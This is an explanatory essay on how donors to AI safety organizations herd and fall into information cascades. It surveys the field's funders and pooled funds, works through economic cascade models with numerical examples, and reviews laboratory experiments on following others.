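# Herding and Information Cascades in AI Safety Donation Decisions

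## How donors to AI safety choose, and what herding means

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Nonprofits that depend on donations do much of this work. Their donors range from foundations that grant hundreds of millions of dollars a year to individuals who give a few thousand. Donors can often see or guess what others have chosen before they choose themselves. They are herding when many of them make the same choice because others made it. Herding can help people who know little benefit from the knowledge of those who know more, but it can also spread one person's mistake to many others.

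Suppose a donor wants to give $5,000 to AI safety at the end of 2026 but has no time to investigate. AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator she could follow if she were giving to global health. GiveWell uses published studies to estimate how much good a donation does, and it shows its reasoning.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Donors want to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can run a trial to test whether a donation does that. In *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, a 2025 discussion on the online forum of effective altruism (a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), one participant asked how much $10 million for a particular organization would reduce the risk of human extinction. The first person to reply said that somebody could make a very rough estimate, but would have to make up the inputs. Readers would disagree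 about the inputs, and different ones would give radically different answers.

Other participants pointed to how quickly the field changes. By one account, a study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. A line of AI safety research can go in and out of fashion in less time than that, and an organization that works with one political party can lose most of its expected value in an election. Another reply was that the field is small, so opinions travel by word of mouth, and anyone who publishes a harsh verdict on colleagues must be able to handle the backlash. The biggest funders also gain little by publishing their analyses, since they will have money to grant whether or not they publish. This last point may matter most to the $5,000 donor, because it implies that informed judgements exist but she cannot read them.

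People have tried to fill the gap. The pseudonymous writer Larks compared AI safety charities every year until 2021. In a thread begun by Eevee (2023), *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Larks later recalled that the work had become huge and somewhat painful and that it was never clear how many people it helped. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes a 20-hour attempt that narrowed more than 50 organizations to six that were seeking donations, but did not rank the six. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 exercise, forecasters estimated the chance of a concrete outcome for each of 18 public funding proposals at three sizes of donation. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the outcome was that a leading AI company or a government institute would document its use of those tools in an official evaluation. Projects that raise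 public awareness did not fit the method, so the forecasters left them out.

### How donors see each other's choices

Without an evaluator, the donor can look at where better-informed people give, and will keep seeing the same few organizations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the field's biggest funder and mainly grants the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds in which evaluators, people who judge applications for funders, make recommendations to the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, to Moskovitz too. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. Manifund is an open website where projects post proposals and anyone can donate. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles all four, partly for people deciding where to give. For the purposes of herding, Coefficient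 Giving, SFF and Longview are large funders because their grants are big and visible enough to influence other donors.

The most direct channel is the recommendation post, a public article listing organizations the writer thinks deserve donations. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, put his most confident picks in bold for readers who did not want to dig deeper. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a shorter set of top picks because he had no time to update the list. Staff at Coefficient Giving publish suggestions for individual donors each holiday season. Such posts vary widely in how carefully their claims are checked. Most of the groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup of advocacy groups by Gates (2026), wrote their own entries, and Gates warned that nobody had independently verified the claims.

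Public grant databases show donors which organizations a funder chose but give few of the reasons, and they are incomplete. Manifund noted that Coefficient Giving's database omits a $160 million grant that the funder announced in July 2026. Organizations also name their funders on their own fundraising pages. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, said in its *2025 Fundraiser* that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. That statement does not explain how either funder reached its decision.

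Donors to a pooled fund let grantmakers choose where their money goes. This is a clear case of deference, which means deliberately adopting someone else's judgement because you think it is better than your own. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), its Emerging Challenges Fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of roughly $700 each.

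In a matching offer, a funder promises to add money as other people give. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, raised $1.8 million from small donors in its December 2025 fundraiser and another $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Public votes are a smaller channel. In the effective altruism forum's yearly Donation Election, users rank organizations, and the result decides who gets a common pot (Tremlett 2025, *Giving Season 2025 Announcement*). One commenter gave to the pot partly because of Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that a majority judges better than a single member if members vote independently and each is right more often than not. Another commenter noted that users can watch the running totals and change their votes, which makes independence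 doubtful. Little AI safety money depends on the election. In 2025, 314 voters divided about $15,000 among two animal welfare groups and a malaria charity (*Donation Election 2025 winners*).

### Pooled funds open to small donors

Until 2026, a small donor who wanted to defer to specialists had two established funds to choose from. The older, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers closed it in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them explained that they had other work that felt more valuable, and that some of the most exciting grants had created legal and reputational risk for the fund's host organization. Longview Philanthropy is closing the other, the Emerging Challenges Fund. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page explains that a public fund needs sustained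 attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. The fund set 30 September 2026 as the cutoff for its final grant round.

EA Funds, the LTFF's parent, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. The new fund accepts donations of any size and makes early-stage grants, typically below $150,000. EA Funds argued that donors without good contacts tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is disproportionately the work that least needs more money. EA Funds has a fundraising interest in this argument, but it is plausible, and EA Funds conceded that some well-connected donors may do better on their own. The fund had no public track record by November 2026, and Manifund found none of its grants in the public database.

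The $5,000 donor could also give to the Risks and Resilience Fund run by Giving What We Can, an organization that recommends places to donate. Since 2023 that fund had relied on two grantmakers, the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* describes the search for replacements. The organization approached eight candidates, but only one, which funds nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation in 2026. Some of the donations received from October onward may go to that candidate, and the fund will hold the rest until a new set of evaluations in early 2027. Another option is Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Giving What We Can lists but has not evaluated. On Manifund, the donor can back individual projects or "regrantors" who make grants on her behalf.

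Other options are meant for donors who give more than she does. Coefficient Giving looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds start at $100,000. Lightcone Commons, a grant platform that opened in 2026, asks that donors see a real chance that they will distribute at least $50,000 in a round.

Advice about these funds can rest heavily on someone else's judgement. Longview pointed its departing donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had not evaluated in depth, and mentioned that this fund had given money to Longview's own fund. The LTFF's managers gave roughly a quarter of their remaining balance to the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can has yet to assess that fund, but treats the gift as a positive signal on its *Transformative AI Fund* page. The gift probably carries some information, but the managers also had a practical motive,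 since a fund that starts with no money has to raise some before it can commit to any project.

### Four reasons donors end up in the same place

Suppose the $5,000 donor and a hundred others all give to one organization. They may have herded, or they may have made the same choice without influencing each other, for example because they had the same evidence. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) traces herding among rational people to learning from others, direct gains from acting alike, and managers' concern for their reputations.

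Donors can make the same choice without copying each other, as when a hundred donors read the same impressive research result and each gives because of it. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, called this "spurious herding". By their test, a person herds if knowing what others decided reverses the decision she would otherwise have made. Investors who all sell shares after a rise in interest rates are not herding by this test, because they are reacting to public news and would have sold without knowing what others did.

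Donors can herd by learning from others' choices, and doing so may be sensible. Suppose a donor once met an organization's researchers and came away unimpressed. Her impression is a private signal, something she knows about the organization that others do not. Then she hears that two large funders support the organization. She may reason that they have looked into it more carefully than she has, and decide to give after all.

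An information cascade is the extreme form of this kind of learning. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on her private information. The donor is in a cascade if she would give whether the meeting had gone well or badly. The next donor then learns nothing about the meeting from her gift, although it looks like another endorsement. Unlike deference, in which a donor trusts somebody else's judgement over her own, a cascade can form among equally well-informed people once enough visible choices favour one option.

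Donors may also gain from giving together. A new project may need $25,000 to run a pilot and have no use for $5,000, so a gift is worth more if others give too. A matching offer works in a similar way. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) counted such effects as herding because people's choices interact, even if nobody learns anything about the quality of what they choose. The interaction can also lead donors to choose different organizations, because once an organization has what it needs, another gift does less good there than elsewhere. Economists call it crowding in when one donor's gift causes others to give more to the same recipient, and crowding out when it causes them to give less.

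Concern for reputation mostly affects people who handle other people's money. A grantmaker may look foolish if an obscure project fails, but can more easily defend a failed grant that other funders also backed. Bikhchandani and Sharma confined this motive to managers who invest for others, and listed a preference for conformity separately. The LTFF manager who explained the fund's closure admitted letting the host organization's constraints, including reputational risk, shape what to consider. Such caution becomes herding only if the safe option is whatever respected funders have already backed. Someone giving her own $5,000 has less to fear, though she may still prefer not to defend an odd choice to her friends.

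So donors who respond to the same evidence are not herding, and a cascade can arise only when donors learn from one another. In practice, a donor can have several motives at once. For example, an offer from SFF to match donations makes a gift go further and also reveals that SFF thinks well of the recipient. Bikhchandani and Sharma warned that it may be impossible to tell intentional from spurious herding in data, because records of what people bought do not include their motives. The warning also applies to grant records. A cascade would produce high funding concentration (the extent to which a field's money comes from few funders or goes to few recipients), but so would a few organizations being plainly better than the rest.

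### Legibility and room for more funding

How much a donor relies on other people's choices depends on what she can check for herself. A grantee is legible if outsiders can easily check its merit from public information. Longview Philanthropy set up the Emerging Challenges Fund for "effective, legible work", and used its private funds for more speculative or confidential projects. A policy group with published reports is more legible than a theorist with an unfinished idea, even if the theorist's work is more valuable.

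Even a donor who is sure that an organization is good needs to know its room for more funding, meaning how much more money it can use before each further dollar does much less good. Few projects publish such figures, but Forethought's fundraising page does. The organization had enough for its basic budget until mid-December 2026, and asked for $2.4 million to carry that budget through to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, announced a public database of AI safety projects, partly because outsiders could not tell a fully funded project from one that needed $30,000 to survive another quarter. More than 50 donors with over $700,000 between them wanted to follow the recommendations of GiveWiki, an earlier site that ranked AI safety projects. GiveWiki lacked the data to take funding gaps into account, so it asked them to check that a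 project was really fundraising.

Missing information of this sort gives donors another reason to watch what the large funders support and what they don't. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes a common worry among would-be donors that if Open Philanthropy, Longview, SFF and the LTFF all passed over a project, perhaps it was not worth funding. Sometimes that is right, but the project may have been too small for those funders or may never have applied. In that case, a donor who stays away is mistaking the lack of a grant for a rejection.

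## The theory of information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently showed how cascades form and how people who learn from one another's choices can all settle on the wrong one. In both models, people have no desire to conform and make the best choices they can with what they can see, but the group still fails to use most of what its members know.

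### Donors who give in turn

Suppose one of two organizations, A and B, is better than the other. Donors initially think each is equally likely to be the better one. Each donor has a private signal that points to the better organization 70% of the time. The donors give one after another. Each can see where earlier donors gave, but not why.

Their reasoning is easiest to follow in odds. The odds on A are the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is, so 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. By Bayes' rule, a donor who gets new evidence multiplies her odds by the probability of that evidence if A is better divided by its probability if B is better. A signal for A has a probability of 70% if A is better and 30% if B is, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3, while a signal for B multiplies them by 3/7.

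Ana gives first. Her signal favours A, so she is 70% confident in A and gives to it. Ben sees her gift and can infer her signal. If his own signal also favours A, his odds are 7/3 times 7/3, which makes him 84% confident, and he gives to A. If his signal favours B, the two signals cancel, leaving him at even odds. Bikhchandani and his co-authors assume he then flips a coin.

Suppose Ben gives to A. Carla, who comes next, cannot tell whether he had a signal for A or flipped a coin. If A is better, someone in Ben's position gives to A 85% of the time (70% with a matching signal, plus half of the other 30%). If B is better, he does so 65% of the time. His gift therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by 85/65, or about 1.3, much less than his signal would if Carla could see it. Together, the two gifts make A 75% likely to be better. If Carla's own signal favours B, her confidence in A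 drops to 57%, which is still more than half, so she gives to A, just as she would have if her signal had favoured A.

Carla is in a cascade. Her gift carries no information about her signal, so the next donor is in the same position and makes the same choice, as does everyone after that. If Ben had given to B, his gift would have cancelled Ana's and Carla would have started afresh. But gifts rarely keep cancelling for long. With 70% signals, the chance that ten donors give without starting a cascade is less than one in 2,000.

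Bikhchandani and colleagues derived the probability that the crowd settles on the better organization. If each signal is right with probability p, this probability is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. The table compares it with the result of a majority vote among 25 donors who each follow their own signal.

| Accuracy of each donor's signal | Crowd is right after a cascade | Majority of 25 independent signals is right |
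|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 69% |
| 60% | 63% | 85% |
| 70% | 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | over 99% |

Donors who copy others choose a little better than they would alone, but much worse than they could if they all pooled their information. Adding more donors would not help, because a cascade normally reflects the private signals of only the first few.

A cascade can also work against a project. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave the example of a journal referee who becomes more likely to reject a paper when he hears that another journal has rejected it. The same could happen to a project that goes from funder to funder. Suppose half of all applications deserve money and each funder's own impression is right 70% of the time. If funders know about earlier rejections, about 20% of good projects never get funded, because after two rejections every later funder rejects the project even if her own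 impression is favourable. If four funders judged a good project without knowing one another's decisions, all four would reject it less than 1% of the time. So a donor who learns that several funders rejected a project should want to know whether they knew about each other's decisions.

In Banerjee's best-known illustration, a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Common opinion slightly favours A, at 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine people have private signals that B is better, but the one person with a signal for A happens to choose first. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so she falls back on common opinion and picks A. Everyone else also picks A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had picked B, the third would have seen that the evidence was divided and followed her own signal to B. By picking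 A, the second person did what was best for herself but hid her signal from the 98 people after her. Banerjee called this harm to others the "herd externality".

Banerjee's formal model has many options, only one of which is good, and some people have no signal at all. If half of the people have a signal and half of the signals are right, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody picks the good option, however large the group is. If everyone chose without seeing the others' choices, a large enough group would almost certainly include people who got it right.

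Donors rarely give in a strict order, and few know about every earlier gift, but the model requires neither. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that it is enough for people to know how many more have chosen one option than the other. Donors can often estimate this roughly from fundraising totals and lists of supporters. The model does require donors to want the same thing and to choose at different times, and for many AI safety donors only the second is clearly true.

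### One recommender and 25 followers

Many small donors know less than the people they watch. Suppose a well-known recommender who is right 80% of the time publicly recommends A. Then 25 followers decide where to give, each with their own signal that is right 70% of the time.

After the recommender picks A, the odds that A is better are 4 to 1. A follower whose own signal favours B multiplies these odds by 3/7 to get 12/7, so she is still 63% confident in A. A follower whose signal agrees is 90% confident. All 25 therefore give to A, and the crowd is right 80% of the time, the same as the recommender alone. Going by the majority of their 25 signals would have been right about 98% of the time. When the recommender is wrong, typically 17 or 18 of the followers have signals favouring the better organization but still give to the other one.

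If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else copies her, even if she knows only slightly more than they do. Bikhchandani and colleagues called this person a "fashion leader". For example, if copying her makes a follower right 80% of the time and using his own signal makes him right only 70% of the time, he has no reason to do anything but copy.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same structure in a setting where everyone who reads a news story sees the same AI verdict on whether it is true. The paper measures how many private impressions the verdict is worth by dividing the logarithm of its odds by the logarithm of the odds from one impression. Readers copy the verdict from the start if it is worth at least one impression. By this measure, the recommender's pick is worth about 1.6 followers' signals, which is enough to outweigh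 any single follower's signal but far less than all 25 combined.

The result is that a slightly worse recommender can be much better for the group. If she is right 71% of the time, every follower copies her and the crowd is right 71% of the time. If she is right 69% of the time, a follower whose signal disagrees will trust herself, and her gift then informs the next donor. By the formulas of Lu and colleagues, the crowd then settles on the better organization about 80% of the time. Even with the original recommender, who is right 80% of the time, the crowd would eventually reach 83% if followers gave her pick slightly less weight than their own signals. Outright copying is better for the crowd only if she is right more than about 84.5% of the time. But a follower who held back like this would sometimes give to an organization she thought was probably worse, for the benefit of donors she will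 never meet. (What she ought to do about that is a separate question.)

Banerjee's remedy is to hide other people's choices from the first few people. Suppose there are 1,000 followers, and the first 25 have to give before they see the recommender's pick or each other's gifts. Those 25 would be right 70% of the time instead of 80%, but the other 975 could follow the majority of the 25 and be right about 98% of the time. Banerjee noted that everyone might agree to this rule in advance, as long as nobody knew yet who would go first.

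### When an organization can use only so much money

The discussion so far has assumed that a gift does the same amount of good however many other people give to the same organization. A similar assumption is roughly true for choosing a restaurant, but organizations have limited room for more funding.

Suppose donors have $2 million to give. The first $1 million given to the better organization does 10 units of good per dollar, and the first $1 million given to the weaker one does 6. Any further money does 2 units per dollar at either organization. Giving all $2 million to the better organization produces 12 million units, 10 million from the first $1 million and 2 million from the second. Giving $1 million to each produces 16 million, and giving everything to the weaker one produces 8 million.

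A crowd that follows the recommender and gives everything to one organization would produce 11.2 million units on average. If it chose the better organization 98% of the time, it would produce about 11.9 million. In this example, better judgement adds 0.7 million units, while splitting the money adds 4.8 million and requires no judgement. Splitting does more good whenever the weaker organization's first dollars achieve more than the stronger one's extra dollars. It would do less good if the weaker organization were useless or harmful, which is a real possibility in AI safety.

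Donors who know how much each organization has raised would not all give to A. Once A has its $1 million, another dollar does 2 units of good there and at least 6 at B, so every later donor switches to B. This sends the money to the right places but reveals nothing about what donors know, because they would switch whatever their signals were. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) proves a general version of this. If crowding can make an option bad enough that people avoid it whatever they believe about its quality, they cannot all keep choosing the same option. They may still learn nothing more, because they can alternate between options forever without revealing their signals.

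Learning can resume if an organization's returns fall gradually. In the recommender example, suppose 10 and 6 units are the value of the first dollars. A follower whose signal favours B will switch to B once A's next dollar does about 12% less good than its first, while a follower whose signal favours A will wait until it does about 34% less. When the drop is between those two levels, each follower's gift reveals her signal.

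All this depends on donors knowing how much of A's funding need has been met. If they don't know, they will keep giving to A long after its best uses for money have run out. Banerjee also considered the opposite case, in which an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it, as with a pilot project that needs a minimum sum. People then herd more, and if the effect is strong enough, they all choose the same option.

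### What breaks a cascade

Cascades are easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. In the recommender example, 25 gifts to A add no evidence beyond the recommender's one pick. Suppose a public report now favours B, and such reports are right 65% of the time. The odds on A fall from 4 to about 2.2. A follower with a signal for B now thinks B is slightly more likely to be better, and gives to it. The report is weaker evidence than any one follower's signal, and it would have had the same effect if 25,000 people had already copied the recommender.

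Bikhchandani and colleagues tested this with a numerical example in which each person's signal is right 75% of the time. Without any public news, the crowd was in the correct cascade 81% of the time by the 1,000th person's choice. This rose to 86% with an average of one piece of news over the whole sequence, each as reliable as one person's signal, and to 98% with an average of ten. They also found that news can do harm if it comes before anyone has chosen. A weak public signal can lead the first people to ignore their own signals, and later people may lose more from this than they gain from the news.

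This fragility helps distinguish cascades from other kinds of herding. If donors stay with an organization because leaving would look bad, or because their gifts achieve more together, each new donor gives the others more reason to stay. In a cascade, later donors copy earlier ones, so their gifts add no evidence about the organization. If one modest piece of bad news makes many donors leave, they were probably relying on very little evidence. If they stay, either they had good reasons of their own or something other than learning from other donors kept them there.

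A donor can also weaken a cascade by publishing her reasons. Suppose Dana follows the recommender and gives to A, but writes that the people she met at B impressed her more. Erik reads this, and his own signal also favours B. With two signals against the recommender's pick, he is only 42% confident in A, so he gives to B. Dana could share her signal and still give to the organization she thought was probably better. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the signals behind them. Both groups behave identically until a cascade begins. After that, only those who see the signals keep learning, and enough contrary signals will change their choices.

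The evidence has to be the donor's own, though. A recommendation post adds little if its author mostly repeats what a large funder thinks, however long the post is. Words also commit a donor to little. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought that choices might be the most credible source of information, because "actions speak louder than words".

Gifts of different sizes could reveal more than a choice between A and B. If donors who were 90% confident gave $9,000 and donors who were 63% confident gave $6,300, anyone could read their signals from the amounts. Eyster and Rabin (2010) credit the economist In Ho Lee with proving that rational people reach the truth if their actions can vary finely enough to show exactly what they believe. Banerjee made a similar point about the size of investments, but added that people have to want to vary it. Many donors don't, because someone with $5,000 who only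 wants to do the most good will give it all to A whether she is 63% or 90% sure. The size of a gift also depends on the donor's wealth, which outsiders usually know little about.

Some donors may have much stronger evidence than others. A former employee of A, for example, might know enough to be right 95% of the time. If her evidence favours B, she is only 17% confident in A even after the recommender picks it, so she gives to B. Other donors can infer that she had a strong reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded that it might be best for the group if the least informed people chose first and the best informed last, though they could not see how this order would arise by itself. Recommenders who publish before the giving season reverse this order, because the better informed then choose first.

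Smith and Sørensen (1996) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that wrong herds can last only if private signals are limited in strength, as when no follower's own evidence ever makes them more than 70% confident. Without such a limit, someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to overturn a mistaken herd. Smith and Sørensen also showed that a herd need not be a cascade, because people may all make the same choice even though strong enough evidence would have led any of them to choose differently. Donations in such a herd keep adding a little information, whereas a cascade brings what Bikhchandani and colleagues, in their survey of the literature, call a "complete blockage of learning".

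Smith and Sørensen (2000) found that when people have different preferences, their choices can stay divided forever without anyone learning anything decisive from them. This seems relevant to AI safety, where one donor may prefer political advocacy and another technical research. When one of them gives to a group, the other cannot easily tell whether the donation reflects knowledge of the group's quality or just a preference for that kind of work.

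A wrong herd that is sure to end may still last a very long time. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) studies how many people choose wrongly before the group settles on the right choice. If private evidence is equally likely to leave a person with any level of confidence from 0 to 100%, the group is certain to settle on the right choice eventually, but the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. A wrong herd looks more convincing the longer it lasts, so breaking it takes increasingly strong, and therefore rarer, evidence.

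Brandl and colleagues then found that a well-meaning planner cannot make the expected number of mistakes finite by choosing how much people see of earlier choices. If people see precise information about what others did, they rely on it and their own choices become uninformative. If they see vague information, they make more mistakes. Subsidies for the unpopular option can solve the problem, but only if the planner can offer them without limit, even though she may hardly ever have to pay. Real groups of donors are finite, so the practical risk is that a few donors with inside knowledge will not correct a popular mistake soon enough to matter.

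### Counting one opinion many times

The donors in these models can recognize a cascade. If they see 25 gifts and work out that all 25 donors were copying, they don't count those gifts as evidence. Eyster and Rabin studied people who fail to make this correction and treat every earlier choice as if it were based only on private evidence.

When everyone can see exactly how confident each earlier person was, the second person's confidence already includes the first person's signal. The third person adds up the first two as if they were separate, so she counts the first signal twice. The fourth person counts it four times, once from the first choice, once from the second and twice from the third, and the fifth counts it eight times. If the first few signals are misleading, later people may never recover, because the early errors grow faster than new evidence arrives.

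Eyster and Rabin chose conditions under which rational people always reach the truth. Private signals could be of any strength, and each choice revealed exactly what the person believed. In simulations, people who double-counted still ended up almost certain of the wrong answer 11% of the time. By the tenth person, 11% of them had less than 5% confidence in the truth, compared with 0.2% of rational people. So neither gifts of varying size nor strong private evidence reliably protects against this mistake.

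Counting copied gifts as independent signals also makes cascades much harder to break. Suppose five followers have copied the recommender. A rational donor still puts the odds on A at 4 to 1, but a donor who treats the five gifts as independent signals puts them at about 277 to 1, which makes her 99.6% confident. If someone then publishes evidence for B that is right 95% of the time, the rational donor changes her mind, while the one who double-counted is still 94% confident in A. After 25 gifts, her odds on A would be above a billion to one. Rational people are rarely both wrong and very sure. Eyster and Rabin calculated that if they start at even odds, they will be 99% confident in the wrong answer at most about 1% of the time.

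Double-counting can even make it harmful to look at what others do, whereas a rational person is never worse off on average for seeing more. In some of Eyster and Rabin's examples, where confident mistakes are especially damaging, people who double-count would do better to ignore everybody else.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people to discount a crowd fully when they see all their neighbours make the same choice. Doing so is hard for an outsider. A donor to AI safety might read a recommendation post, see two funders named on the organization's fundraising page and hear that a friend has given. Only one of these four endorsements is independent if the post's writer and the second funder both relied on the first funder, and the friend relied on the post. Few public records would let the donor find out whether this had happened.

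### Donors who ask the same AI

Donors can also share a source by asking similar AI systems where to give and getting the same answer. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) models this kind of situation with financial analysts who recommend stocks one after another. A certain share of the analysts see the same AI signal, and the others each see an independent signal. Every analyst sees what earlier analysts recommended, but not which of them used AI.

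When some people repeat an AI's answer, a run of identical choices may reflect several people's evidence or one AI answer repeated several times. This repetition produces longer runs, which can start a cascade. But sensible people know this and give such runs less weight, so they keep using their own signals for longer.

Wang found that an AI less accurate than people's own signals makes wrong cascades more likely if more than half of people use it. If only a few do, and people flip a coin when undecided, wrong cascades become less likely, because the extra caution outweighs the repetition. If undecided people follow their own signals instead, any use of the AI makes wrong cascades more likely.

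If an AI is accurate enough, everyone ends up following its recommendation. When people's own signals are right 70% of the time, the AI has to be right more than 84.5% of the time for this to happen. At some point an AI user will contradict the prevailing choice, which reveals the AI's recommendation to everyone else, and they then follow it. The crowd is therefore wrong exactly as often as the AI, whether most people use AI or hardly anyone does. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the crowd is wrong 10% of the time. That is better than the 25% in the simple model without AI, but worse than the 2% that a majority of 25 independent signals would achieve.

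When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, improving it can lead to worse results. In Wang's example, where a tenth of people use AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by about three or four percentage points at certain levels of accuracy. At these levels, a small improvement in the AI means that fewer people have to agree with its answer before everyone else stops using their own signals.

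Wang assumes that all AI users get exactly the same answer and that the share of users is fixed, and suggests relaxing both assumptions in future work. People may also trust AI less than the theory requires. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to data from an experiment in which people judged news stories in sequence. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own first impressions barely more than half the time, so they should all have copied the AI. On average, they gave the AI's verdict only about half the weight of their own impression, though a minority trusted it more than themselves. The AI's influence relative to that of other people's judgements was greater when participants saw its verdict before forming an impression.

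In simulations, Lu and colleagues found that the crowd kept more of its information when different people saw different AI signals. Donors could try to get this benefit by asking several AI systems, though this would help less if those systems had all learned about AI safety organizations from the same few recommendation posts.

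## Laboratory experiments on following others

In a laboratory, researchers know what each participant learned privately, so they can tell when someone sets aside their own information to follow others. They can rarely do this with donation records. None of the experiments described here involved AI safety donors, and most had nothing to do with charity.

### Guessing the urn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the cascade model into a game. The experimenters picked one of two urns without revealing which, and each participant privately saw one ball from it. The ball indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time. Participants then guessed the urn one after another, knowing the earlier guesses but not which balls the others had seen. They earned money for a correct guess.

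Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later re-examined 45 of these rounds, each with six guesses, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. They found an unbroken cascade in 64% of them and a cascade that someone broke in another 27%. When the balls are this informative, the theory implies that between 20% and 29% of cascades settle on the wrong urn, depending on how often undecided people follow their own ball.

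Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the basic result. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people reason as the theory assumes. In their experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained choices much better than Bayes' rule. The two rules are hard to tell apart in many rounds, because a participant whose ball agrees with the crowd makes the same guess under both.

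Six guesses are also too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 guesses with students in California. A cascade started in every sequence, but the first one lasted to the end in only 25. In the others, cascades kept breaking and forming again, on average between three and eight times per sequence.

When people went against the crowd, their own ball contradicted it 84% of the time. Choices still depended on private signals, so by the strict definition these runs of matching choices were herds, not cascades. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when the loss in expected payoff is larger. Leaving the crowd reduces your expected payoff less when your own ball favours the other urn, so a departure is evidence against the crowd's choice. In their model, beliefs eventually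 reach the truth.

In the laboratory, cascades corrected themselves, but slowly. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was on the right urn a little over 21% of the time, while a right cascade that broke was followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Nearly four in five of the wrong cascades that broke therefore formed again on the same wrong urn. If donors behave similarly, an organization that loses a few supporters and then regains its popularity has only weak evidence that it deserves it.

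Cascades also lasted longer when private signals were more accurate. In one extra session, where each ball was right 75% of the time, 28 of 30 cascades held to the end, compared with 5 of 172 when each ball was right 56% of the time.

### Following too little, and following too much

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) measures how strongly people favor their own signals when they should follow others. It combines data from 13 experiments, covering almost 30,000 decisions, enough to estimate which choice would have paid better in each situation given how people actually behaved. When following others was the better choice, participants did it only 44% of the time. The average participant abandoned her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough.

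The true bias is probably smaller. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, noted that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figure. In small samples, these estimates can be far off. For four groups of participants, they implied that the first person to guess should have contradicted her own signal, which cannot be right because she had no other information.

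To see how much this mattered, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who understood the evidence correctly but sometimes made mistakes. Weizsäcker's method made these players look biased. It implied that they chose correctly only 61% of the time when they should have followed others, but the figure was 88% when calculated with the true reliability.

The corrected method still showed a bias towards one's own signal when applied to a nearly identical set of real experiments. People followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was better. But their mistakes cost them little, since even where they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them. The average participant was as likely to follow the crowd as her own signal when she should have been 61% confident in the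 crowd (odds of about 1.6 to 1).

In the theoretical examples, Carla gave to A although she was only 57% confident in it. Most people in the laboratory would have gone with their own signal in her position. In the recommender example, a follower whose signal disagrees with the recommender's pick is 63% confident in that pick, and only slightly more than half of people would follow at that level of confidence.

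Suppose exactly half of such followers stick to their own signals, and all 25 respond only to the recommender. If B is really better, about nine of them will give to B. If A is better, only about four will. An observer could therefore learn something from the number who give to B, whereas in the theory all 25 give to A in both cases. A moderate bias towards one's own judgement makes each follower slightly less likely to choose the better option, but it gives later donors more information.

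In *The Wisdom Of Others*, the economist Hanson proposed that the bias may exist because copying others suggests that you lack confidence in your own information and analysis. A commenter thought it more plausible that people distrust information that is not their own. Both explanations could apply to donors, particularly those who pride themselves on thinking independently.

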